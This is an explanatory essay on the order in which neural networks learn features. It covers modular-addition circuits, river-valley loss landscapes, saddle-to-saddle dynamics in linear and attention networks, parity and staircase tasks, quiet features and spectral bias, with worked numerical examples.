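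It is also doubtful that greedy learning implies random arrival times. Gradient descent can improve many circuits at once, each from a small initial advantage. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that when a network with one hidden layer starts with small weights, each neuron develops almost independently. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned with the output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest and becomes dominant. In a network of 512 neurons learning addition modulo 23, every neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all eleven available frequencies. Since many neurons develop in parallel, two circuits can finish forming at nearly the same time because their initial advantages were nearly equal.

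The time between circuits forming may therefore depend on how unequal the circuits are. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the researchers encoded the numbers in a modular-addition task using three waves of different frequencies, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies one by one, strongest first. The more common encoding gives every number its own input, which makes all the frequencies equally strong in the data. Any differences between them then come only from the random starting weights, so near-ties should be common.

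Circuits for modular addition also help one another. With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. In addition modulo 59, for example, if the correct answer scores 1, the runner-up scores 0.994. A circle with another frequency places the same two answers farther apart, so the network can distinguish them more easily when it combines the scores.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested this by removing all but a few circles from trained networks. Networks left with one circle could not do the task, those with two still had a considerable loss, and those with three had a loss close to zero. If each new circle makes the next more useful, networks should tend to learn them in groups. In the toy calculation for the mixed images, by contrast, each circuit works by itself and the second adds less than the first.

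Ding and colleagues also found that the starting weights largely determine which circles survive. A frequency's initial strength correlated with its survival rate at 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others before training, it survived almost every time. This fits the idea that training reaches whatever is easiest to reach from its starting point, but here what is easiest depends on chance differences between mathematically equivalent circuits.

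### How much the 2023 experiments establish

The main weakness is that, before the landscape study, the authors trained the network further to make it accurate on digits alone and grids alone, which strengthened the circuits they then tried to separate. They report that quick checks on a network trained only on mixed images gave qualitatively similar but less interpretable results. The detailed evidence for sloped valleys therefore comes from the modified network, although the evidence that networks learn both methods by default comes from the network before this extra training.

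The landscape study also starts from a finished network and moves outward. It shows that channels lead down to the solution, but it doesn't show that training followed one of them. In the two-variable example, a network that started at (1, 1) would move straight down the diagonal and learn both circuits together, yet a later survey around the origin would still find the same two valleys. Only the modular-addition experiment recorded the order of learning directly, and it found evidence for both routes.

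Both networks were small, and the authors mostly used smooth sigmoid units, which make second derivatives easier to work with. Doubling the number of weights roughly quadruples the computation needed to find Hessian eigenvectors. The authors suggested studying large models one layer or subsystem at a time but had not tried it.

The two essays also give different sizes for the patterns, 4×4 in the essay on the prior and 6×6 in the companion essay. A reader pointed out the slip in the comments under *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, and the reply confirmed 6×6. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because a 4×4 grid allows 65,536 patterns and a 6×6 grid about 69 billion.

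The code is public, but neither experiment appears to have a published replication. The companion essay also describes a method for finding circuits without knowing in advance what they do. The method pushes the weights of a modular-addition network away from the minimum until one circuit breaks. In the essay's example, all four displayed circles were intact after 10 units of deformation, and one had broken after 15. The authors promised a fuller explanation, and a reader later asked whether it had appeared.

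The most similar later work is *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025). They also treat circuits as directions in weight space, and look for a small set of directions that can reconstruct the loss gradients of individual examples. Their method is meant to find circuits in a trained network, and doesn't test whether sloped valleys guide training from one circuit to the next.

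### River valleys in language-model training

Researchers who train language models arrived at a similar image through a puzzle about learning rates. Under a common schedule called *warmup-stable-decay*, the learning rate rises briefly, stays high for most of training and then drops quickly. During the stable phase, the loss stays higher than under a schedule that lowers the rate gradually. The loss then falls sharply during the decay, and the model often ends up better than one trained on the gradual schedule.

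Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this with a river-valley landscape in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*. Large, noisy steps make the weights bounce between the valley's steep walls while they drift downstream along the river at the bottom. The measured loss is the height of the river plus the extra height from bouncing. Speed along the river is proportional to the learning rate. The extra loss from bouncing is also proportional to the learning rate under simplifying assumptions, including a straight river.

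Suppose over some stretch of training, a slow run lowers the river part of the loss by 0.10 and bouncing adds 0.15. At twice the learning rate, the river part falls by 0.20, but bouncing adds 0.30. The fast run then has a loss 0.05 higher than the slow one, even though it has travelled twice as far along the river. If both runs cut their learning rates to nearly zero, the bouncing dies away and the fast run's loss is 0.10 lower. The decay phase mostly reveals progress made earlier, though the weights also move a little farther downstream during it.

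Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. They prove that gradient descent follows the river closely if all other directions are distinctly steeper and the river turns slowly.

To look for such a valley, they trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and compared the weights after 20 billion and 25 billion *tokens*, the word pieces that language models process. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped along the straight line between the two sets of weights, as it would between opposite walls of a valley. When the learning rate decayed between those two points in training, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the first set to the second. The dip is good evidence that the weights were bouncing between valley walls, but noisy steps in an ordinary bowl would also produce a dip.

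Another experiment bears more directly on hidden progress. Wen and colleagues trained models with 600 million weights on 50 billion tokens, some with warmup-stable-decay and some with a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. The two schedules can reach similar losses, but the warmup-stable-decay model was the better starting point for training on another 50 billion tokens.

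*AMUSE* cites further support from experiments that split each update into a steep part and a flat part. Applying only the steep part did not reduce the training loss, while the flat part remained effective. The idea has gone by several names. *Through the River* (2025), which uses it to analyse training methods that need no planned decay, lists "ill-conditioned valley", "ravine" and "basin" among related terms.

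Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, extended the theory to *momentum*, a standard technique that averages recent gradients to smooth the path. They proved that momentum barely changes the speed along a flat, slowly turning river at a given learning rate. It damps the bouncing, though, which raises the largest usable learning rate by a factor of about

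$$\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the older gradients keep. At the common setting of 0.9, the factor is 19.

Lu and colleagues tested this on a language model with about 20 million weights. At a learning rate of 1, training diverged without momentum but reached low losses with $\beta$ at 0.9 or 0.95. At a learning rate of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.95 made little difference. Both results fit the theory. The largest usable learning rate also grew with $\beta$ as expected, although they had to add fitted corrections to match the exact curve.

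### Two different kinds of valley

The sloped example from earlier satisfies the main part of the river definition. At (1.73, 0), the curvature is 0.02 along the floor and about 6 across it, and the gradient points along the floor. If $e=0$, the gradient is zero there, so the valley is level and has no river. The definition also fails near the origin, where the curvature is the same in every direction, so no direction is flattest. Both accounts therefore describe a fast drop into a channel, followed by slow progress along a floor that still descends.

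The two groups seem to have measured different kinds of channel. A river runs along the flattest direction, but the directions Vaintrob and Rimsky found for their circuits were among the steepest near the minimum. Vaintrob and Rimsky also describe several channels, one for each circuit, meeting in a basin. Wen and colleagues analyse a single river and leave wider ones, with several flat directions, to future work. They studied language models in the middle of training, so the difference in curvature may be partly because the two groups measured at different stages of training.

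Wen and colleagues also have another explanation of what makes the floor flat. They propose that predictable tokens, such as those that complete a fact, contribute flat directions, and uncertain ones contribute steep directions. To show this, they made up a language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best solution, the total curvature from a city equals

$$1-\sum_j p_j^2,$$

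where $p_j$ is the share of its residents with name $j$. A city with ten equally common names has a curvature of 0.9. If 99 percent of residents are called Ken, it is about 0.02.

When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on such data, decaying the learning rate helped more with the varied cities, and the correlation between a city's uncertainty and the improvement was 0.39. On the predictable cities, the model with the constant rate did slightly better. The apparent order of learning can thus depend on the learning rate, because a model's progress on uncertain tokens may show up in its loss only once the bouncing stops.

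This account has no mechanism for learning one circuit after another. In the made-up language, the total loss is an average of separate losses, one for each city, and each city has its own weights. Training reduces all of these losses at the same time, though at different speeds, and none has to finish before another can start. The two-variable example may also differ from language models in how the valley walls change. Its walls become gentler as training moves down the floor, whereas *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* cites a conjecture that the walls in language models become steeper as the loss falls.

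Evidence for river valleys in language models therefore supports the general idea that training moves slowly along a descending valley floor, but it doesn't confirm that the floor leads from one circuit to another. The closest evidence on that point is earlier work, cited by Wen and colleagues, in which a large learning rate made networks oscillate on subtle classification rules while they kept learning more deterministic features.

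## Can learning one feature at a time be derived from gradient descent?

Learning one feature at a time can be derived from gradient descent in a very simple kind of network, the *deep linear network*. It has two or more layers of weights but lacks the nonlinear units that ordinary networks have between layers, so it can compute only what a single layer could. Its training is still complicated because the layers multiply each other, so the slope for each weight depends on the other weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations exactly for certain starting weights, and many later theories about the order of learning build on their solution.

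### Two features in a linear network

In a linear network, a feature is a pattern in the inputs paired with a pattern in the outputs. How strongly the two go together in the training data is measured by $s$ (formally, a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs). Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the starting weights line up with the features. Each feature then has its own weight $a$ from the input pattern to the hidden layer and its own weight $b$ from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network reproduces the feature with strength $u=ab$, and has learned it completely when $u=s$.

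Each feature therefore behaves like the two-weight network $abx$ used earlier to illustrate saddles, with $s$ as the target. Its share of the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, and gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, both barely move. The difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes, which means that two weights that start near zero stay almost equal as they grow. Setting $a=b$ and applying the product rule gives

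$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-ab) = 2u\,(s-u).$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing toward the limit of its food supply. While $u$ is small it grows exponentially, at a rate set by $s$, and it levels off as it approaches $s$. Starting from $u_0$, the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\dfrac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

and the feature is half-learned at

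$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

Suppose the data contain a strong feature with $s=3$ and a weak one with $s=1$, and both start at $u=0.001$. The strong feature is half-learned at $\tau\ln(2999)/6 \approx 1.33\,\tau$, and the weak one is half-learned at $\tau\ln(999)/2 \approx 3.45\,\tau$. When the strong feature is half-learned, the weak one has reached only 1.4 percent of its final strength.

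The delay comes from having two layers. With a single layer and the same data, the equation would be $\tau\,dw/dt = s-w$, and every feature would be half-learned at time $0.69\,\tau$, regardless of its strength.

A greedy learner would also learn the strong feature first, since it accounts for 4.5 of the initial loss of 5. But here gradient descent learns both features at the same time, at different speeds. The two equations don't involve each other, so the weak feature would take $3.45\,\tau$ even if the strong one were absent from the data. In Vaintrob and Rimsky's account, the search for the next circuit starts inside the valley of the last one, and nothing in this derivation corresponds to that.

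The solution is still fairly accurate when some of its restrictive assumptions are dropped. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights, where features compete, and the learning curves stayed close to the formula. The curves for a network with nonlinear tanh units also stayed close to it on the same task, although the researchers warn that this probably depends on the problem.

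Random batches don't seem to change the order either. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise of SGD to the equations. In their simulations, a six-layer linear network learned five features from strongest to weakest with or without the noise, which only slowed learning.

### Why small starting weights produce plateaus

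The climb from 10 to 90 percent of a feature's final strength takes $2.2\,\tau/s$, which is $0.73\,\tau$ for the strong feature and $2.2\,\tau$ for the weak one. The starting size doesn't appear in that expression. It affects only the wait beforehand:

| Starting size $u_0$ | Strong feature half-learned | Weak feature half-learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 τ | 1.10 τ | 0.54 τ |
| 0.001 | 1.33 τ | 3.45 τ | 2.12 τ |
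| 0.000001 | 2.49 τ | 6.91 τ | 4.42 τ |

When training starts from 0.1, the network learns the two features at overlapping times, and the loss falls in one smooth curve. When it starts from a millionth, the loss stays nearly flat until the network learns the strong feature, then levels off again until it learns the weak one. During the second plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where it has learned the strong feature but almost none of the weak one.

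*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) states the limiting case as a theorem. As the starting scale $\rho$ shrinks, the time the network spends near each saddle grows like $\ln(1/\rho)$, while the jump to the next saddle takes a fixed time. Between jumps, the network computes the best approximation to the target that the features learned so far allow.

Because this effect is logarithmic, starting a thousand times smaller only doubles the time between learning the two features. A clear difference in the features' strength matters more for producing separate stages. Two features of equal strength and equal starting size would be learned at the same time, however small the starting size.

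### From one saddle to the next

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea beyond linear networks to networks whose layers are built from interchangeable units. These units may be neurons, the kernels that scan an image in a convolutional network, or the attention heads that let a language model combine information from different positions in a text.

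Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, and we add a second unit whose weights are all zero. For common kinds of unit, the larger network computes the same function and the gradient of its loss is still zero, so training would stay there. But two units can usually do better than one, so this point is typically a saddle rather than a minimum. In the same way, the best solution with two units becomes a saddle for a network with three.

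A unit whose weights are all zero stays that way during training, and two identical units stay identical. A wide network in such a state trains as if it were narrower. If a small disturbance frees just one unit, the network follows the path that the narrower network would take with one more unit, until it comes close to the best solution for that width. Training then slows down again because the network is near the next saddle.

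On this account, a function is "simple" if a few units can express it. For linear networks, the number of units needed amounts to the number of independent features. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, it amounts to the number of kinks in the function. This definition depends on the architecture, so a function that one attention head can express may be complicated for a convolutional network.

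The saddles exist for almost any network of this type, but Zhang and colleagues name two conditions for training to visit them. The starting weights must be close to a state in which the network behaves like one too narrow for the task, and the escape from each saddle must free only one or a few additional units. Large random starting weights violate the first condition. Networks of tanh units can violate the second, because their weights line up in a way that does not make them equivalent to a narrower tanh network. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks with particular kinds of unit, and the evidence for deeper networks comes from simulations.

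### Order from the data and order from the starting weights

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways that one unit or feature can pull ahead of the others. One occurs in linear networks, where all the units grow together toward the strongest feature, then toward the next. The data cause this separation, because stronger features grow at faster exponential rates.

In simplified attention layers, heads grow at different times because their starting weights differ. Each head grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, as in $dv/dt=v^2$, so a small lead becomes a large one. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second has only reached 0.038 when the first reaches 1. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.8 by then.

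These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations with three features:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Features closer in strength | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Features equal in strength | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

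Extra heads help because, with more random draws from the same range, the largest starting values lie closer together, so the next head is less far behind.

Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus too. At intermediate sizes the plateaus are faint, but the network still learns functions of roughly increasing complexity. Zhang and colleagues also found that plateaus can appear even when training doesn't begin near a saddle. When they gave a linear network large weights that covered too few features, the loss dropped quickly before the plateaus appeared. A network whose loss curve starts smoothly may therefore still learn in stages.

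*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attention model, in which each newly active head learns the strongest feature not yet learned. Initialisation determines the order in which heads become active and how long the wait is before each one, but the data determine which feature each head learns. Initialisation also determines the feature only when several are equally strong.

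### Learning from the remaining error

*Alternating Gradient Flows* comes closer to the greedy search of the low-hanging-fruit prior. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into *dormant* ones, too small to affect the output, and *active* ones. The *utility* of a dormant neuron is the average, over the training data, of its output multiplied by the error that the active neurons leave:

$$\text{utility} = \text{average of}\;\big(\text{neuron's output} \times \text{remaining error}\big).$$

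During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns toward the nearby direction with the highest utility and grows at a rate set by that utility. When one becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active neurons, which adjust together until they can't lower the loss any further. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utilities of the neurons still dormant, and the cycle repeats.

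Here the features already learned do affect what comes next, because they change the error left for a new feature to reduce. In the earlier modular-addition task with three waves, a wave's maximum utility is proportional to the cube of its strength. The middle wave is half as strong as the strongest, so at the outset its maximum utility is an eighth as large. Learning the three waves, strongest first, lowers the loss by 5, 1.25 and 0.31, so in this task the quickest feature to learn is also the one that lowers the loss most.

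A neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility crosses a threshold that depends on its starting size, so a neuron that starts much closer to its threshold can activate before one that would have reduced the loss more. The cycle can also undo earlier steps, since active neurons sometimes shrink and become dormant again while the group adjusts.

This procedure has been proved to match gradient flow for *diagonal* linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, as the starting weights shrink toward zero. For other networks, it closely matches simulations, but there is no general proof yet.

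All of these results rely on small starting weights. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that networks can still learn features incrementally without them, for targets that depend on a few hidden directions in the input. The learning process is then more complicated, because growth in one part of the network can hinder growth in another.

### Training rules that change the order

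The derivation is specific to gradient descent. *Muon*, an optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that it changes all the directions in a weight matrix by about the same amount. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares an idealised version of Muon with gradient descent on linear networks. With this version, $a$ and $b$ grow at the same constant speed for every feature, so $u$ grows like $t^2$ and reaches $s$ at a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. In suitable units, the weak feature from the earlier example is learned at time 1 and the strong one at 1.73, whereas gradient descent learns the strong one first.

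This affects how the trained network generalises. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers into four fixed vectors, with seven input encodings and seven output channels. They trained it on 14 of the 49 pairings of encoding and channel. With SGD, the network learned the shared rule and got the unseen pairings right. With the idealised Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but memorised each one separately.

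*Sharpness-aware minimisation* also changes the order in which a network learns features. It steers toward flat regions by computing each slope at a nearby point of higher loss. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) finds that the method can amplify minor features before major ones, by a mechanism that doesn't involve escaping from saddles. In the attention model that Gangavarapu and colleagues analyse, it brings the learning times of different features closer together.

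Gangavarapu and colleagues think this evenness is useful. They imitated it by repeating or varying training examples that a small model was slow to learn, and the accuracy of several language models on mathematical problems improved by up to 18 percent in relative terms. Gradual learning helped in the translation task, but there is little reason to expect the same order of learning to suit both tasks. The translation network had to find one rule behind many cases, while the language models needed practice on hard cases they were learning poorly.

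### When no partial solution helps

So far every feature has had some correlation with the right answer by itself. The sparse parity task described earlier offers no such help, and three hidden inputs are enough to show why. If the correct answer is $z_1z_2z_3$ and a network has found only the first two inputs, so that it outputs $z_1z_2$, multiplying its output by the correct answer gives

$$z_1z_2 \times z_1z_2z_3 = z_3,$$

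because each squared term is 1. As $z_3$ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the network is right half the time, exactly as if it had found nothing. Any other incomplete set of the inputs fails in the same way.

The sum used earlier to illustrate the leap, $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$, is called a *staircase* function, and learning only some of its terms already lowers the error. The terms are uncorrelated, so a network that outputs zero has a mean squared error of 4, and each term it learns lowers the error by 1. For the single product $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, a network that outputs zero has an error of 1, and outputting a product of only some of the four variables doesn't lower it.

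Abbe and colleagues trace the difference to how steep the slope is at the start of training. For a product of $k$ inputs hidden among $d$, the slope toward a relevant input is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. With 100 inputs, that is about 1 for the staircase's first term and about 0.001 for the product of four. The number of steps needed to distinguish the slope from noise grows like 1 over its square, which accounts for the million steps that their leap measure predicts for the product. In the staircase, learning $z_1$ steepens the slope toward $z_2$, and so on for each later input.

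They tested this with a network of 300 neurons and 100 inputs. The target had four terms, which used the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in sequence, and the loss plateaued before each drop. The terms took on the order of $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, respectively.

Adding a simpler term to a target can make it far easier to learn, even though the target looks more complex. Learning the product of six hidden inputs should take on the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, steps. If the target also contains the product of the first three, learning it should take on the order of $100^2$, or ten thousand, steps. Methods that only reweight a fixed set of features don't benefit from the added term, and need on the order of $100^6$ examples in both cases.

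The leap also depends on how the network is trained, however. These figures assume that the network sees each example once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that seeing the same batch just twice lets gradient descent make progress on a much broader class of targets than staircases. The proof by Abbe and colleagues that training moves from saddle to saddle also covers only the case where the leaps get larger as training proceeds.

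### Progress while the loss is flat

Networks eventually learn parities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every step must lower the loss. They can learn them because the slope of the loss contains a weak signal, which Barak and colleagues identified in 2022. The simplest example is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. The slope for each weight measures how well the correct answer, multiplied by that weight's input, predicts whether the inputs add up to a positive number. The correct answer is a product of $k$ relevant inputs, so multiplying it by a relevant input cancels that input and leaves $k-1$, while multiplying it by an irrelevant one leaves $k+1$. Shorter products are better predictors when there are many inputs. With 51 inputs and a product of four, the slope is about 0.0011 for a relevant weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one.

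So the relevant weights move about sixteen times as fast as the others while the network's answers are still no better than guesses. Barak and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values during training, and found that this distance rose steadily along the plateau. They proved that when an idealised network learns products of at least three inputs, nearly all of the training time passes before the error drops below 49 percent. They also trained a deep network to almost perfect accuracy on a parity task for which training one layer at a time never beat guessing. A layer can therefore be worth learning even if it would be useless without the layers above it.

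Parity is an artificial worst case, but similar things happen in more ordinary calculations. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on ten tasks such as binary addition and searching a graph. On six of them, the loss stayed nearly flat or fell slowly as training compute increased, then dropped sharply. During the slow phase, *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, could already detect intermediate results such as the carry bits in addition. Naidu and colleagues call these *quiet features*.

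Binary addition shows why a network can learn to compute a carry without reducing its loss. Each digit of the sum is the parity of two input digits and a carry. A network that uses only the carry has a 50 percent chance of getting the sum digit right, which is no better than guessing. Naidu and colleagues offer a similar but more general explanation, that these tasks are all-or-nothing, so partial competence hardly affects the loss.

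To test whether the networks use the carry, it was erased from the internal activity of networks that could add 16-bit numbers. This raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. Erasing another quiet feature, a digit of the first number, had no effect at 16 bits but harmed performance considerably at 32.

This shows that the finished network depends on the carry, but not that the later drop required the carry learned during the plateau. Many quiet features became harder to read after the drop, so the networks may have replaced them. Some features also appeared together even though the standard algorithm computes one from the other, which makes it doubtful that the networks learned building blocks in a strict sequence.

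In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks and found that the attention pattern, meaning which parts of the input the network uses, improves slowly while the loss is flat. Intervening on that pattern during training significantly changed the length of the plateau, which is more direct evidence that the pattern plays a causal role. The networks often had a partial solution during the plateau, so they had already learned the part of the task that reduces the loss early.

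### Must each step pay off at once?

In a strict sense, every step of gradient flow does. If the weights follow the slope exactly, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the slope:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\lVert \nabla L\rVert^2.$$

The loss can't stay perfectly constant while the weights move. Quiet features are compatible with this because the loss can fall too slightly to notice, especially when random batches make the measured loss fluctuate.

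Even the linear network makes hidden progress of this kind. By the time the strong feature was half-learned, the weak one had grown fourteenfold, from 0.001 to 0.014. That growth lowered the loss by only about 0.013, out of an initial 5, so anyone watching just the loss would have concluded that the network was learning only the strong feature.

The low-hanging-fruit prior therefore needs a weaker condition than the examples given for it suggest. There must be some slope toward a circuit, but the circuit doesn't have to produce a visible improvement when it forms. The steepness of that slope largely determines how long training takes. A network can still learn a circuit whose two parts are useless separately, but this takes longer, and the training time rises sharply with the number of parts that have to come together. This is why a network can learn a 20-step staircase in an amount of training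 that is too short for it to learn a parity of 20 inputs.

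## What makes a feature easy?

If "easy" just means "learned early", no experiment could contradict the claim that networks learn easy features first. Some of the evidence is nearly circular in this way. Arpit and colleagues saw separate runs get the same images right early on and conjectured that these were "easy examples". Calling the images easy doesn't explain what they have in common or predict which images in a new collection would be learned early.

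To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of ease that they can calculate without observing the order in which a network learns features. Such measures include the strength of a feature in a linear network, the leap, and the number of units a function needs. But these are hard to apply to photographs, because nobody has a list of the features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length instead. Most experiments rely on two other properties, which are how rapidly a function fluctuates and how many pixels one has to consider together to notice a pattern.

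### Slow waves before fast ones

Almost any function of one number is a sum of sine waves. The low-frequency waves capture its gradual changes, and the high-frequency waves capture its rapid ones. *Spectral bias* is the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency part first.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50. The network learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. A wave's share of the squared error is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so in that case the network learned the highest-frequency wave last even though it contributed a hundred times as much to the initial loss as the lowest-frequency wave.

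The reason is easiest to see in very wide networks. A training step on one input also changes the network's output on other inputs, and a function called the *neural tangent kernel* describes how large this effect is. If the target varies slowly, the errors on neighbouring inputs have the same sign, so correcting one also reduces the others. If the target varies quickly, neighbouring errors have opposite signs and the corrections partly cancel.

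Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that training then splits into separate directions, the eigenfunctions of the kernel. In the idealised case, the error along each direction shrinks exponentially at its own rate:

$$\text{error}_i(t) = \text{error}_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

The rate $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel. It depends on the architecture and the inputs, and we can calculate it before training, so this measure of ease isn't circular. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that the time needed to learn a wave of frequency $k$ grows like $k^2$. A wave of frequency 50 should take about a hundred times as long as one of frequency 5.

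We can apply this rule to the experiment with the stronger fast waves, although that network was deeper than the ones the theory covers. At the start, learning a wave of amplitude $A$ lowers the loss at a speed proportional to $\lambda A^2$. The amplitudes were proportional to $k$ and $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, so these effects cancel and all ten waves lower the loss equally fast at first. Learning the highest-frequency wave also lowers the loss the most in total. But gradient descent learns all ten waves at once, and it finishes the lowest-frequency wave first. "Low-hanging" must therefore refer to how quickly training can finish a feature, because how much the feature lowers the loss predicts the wrong order here.

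Low-frequency functions aren't always easy to learn. *The Convergence Rate* also shows that two-layer networks can't learn certain low-frequency functions if their neurons lack bias terms, the constants that neurons normally add to their inputs. The theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, which is only approximately true of real networks. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the fixed-kernel description stopped being accurate once the kernel could change. In narrow networks, the changing kernel strengthened its lowest-frequency components, which reinforced the bias toward low frequencies, but there is still no formal theory of this case.

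The frequency of a function also depends on where the data lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped curve and trained networks on signals that oscillated along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the networks learned high-frequency signals. On a flower with 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times in one lap. A signal that oscillates in step with the petals has a high frequency along the curve, but a network can compute it from the distance to the centre, which changes slowly across the plane.

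### Frequency in photographs

For image classifiers, "frequency" can mean two things. *Image frequency* describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture, so it is low for a clear sky and high for a wire mesh. *Function frequency* describes how quickly the network's output changes as the picture changes. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which can be low even when the network is responding to a very fine pattern.

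Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured function frequency by making each training label slightly less certain, by an amount that rose and fell as a sine wave across the space of possible images. They then checked when the network began to reproduce that wave on new images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

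In a second test, the researchers gradually blended one photograph into another and tracked how the network's answers changed. As training went on, the answers changed more sharply between photographs of different classes but more smoothly between two CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class, so the networks didn't become more complex everywhere. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the answers within a class became smoother for some architectures and less smooth for others.

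CIFAR-10 networks also most readily learned label distortions that depended on low-frequency image patterns, meaning broad patterns of light and dark. Such patterns are common in natural photographs, which may give the network more examples to learn from. They are also stronger than fine patterns, and convolutional networks may learn them more easily whatever the data. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

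### Averages before correlations

Another way to measure ease is by the *order* of a statistic, the number of pixel values it multiplies together. The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic. The covariance of two pixels, which measures whether they tend to be bright together, is second-order. Edges and shapes involve many pixels, and much of the information about them is in higher-order statistics.

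In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that networks classify with low-order statistics first and use higher orders later, which they called the *distributional simplicity bias*. They first showed it in a single artificial neuron, which can separate two classes only with a straight boundary. The neuron first used the difference between the class averages, then also the variances and covariances, and finally fourth-order statistics.

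The second stage can improve accuracy by using the variances of the inputs as well as their averages. Suppose two classes differ by 1, on average, in each of two inputs, and the variation within each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for the first input and 3 for the second. A neuron that uses only the averages weights both inputs equally and classifies about 62 percent of cases correctly. A neuron that also uses the variances gives the second input a ninth of the first's weight and classifies about 70 percent correctly. Both neurons separate the classes with a straight line, so the second function uses more information about the data without being more complex.

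For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues made three imitations of CIFAR-10. They trained the same network on each imitation, with the same starting weights, and tested it on real photographs. For a while, each of these networks did as well as one trained on the real data:

| Training images | What the imitation preserves | Steps with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from a bell-curve distribution for each class | Averages and covariances | About 50 |
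| Images from an older type of generator | Some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

In the first 50 steps, then, the edges and shapes in the real photographs had no measurable effect on accuracy.

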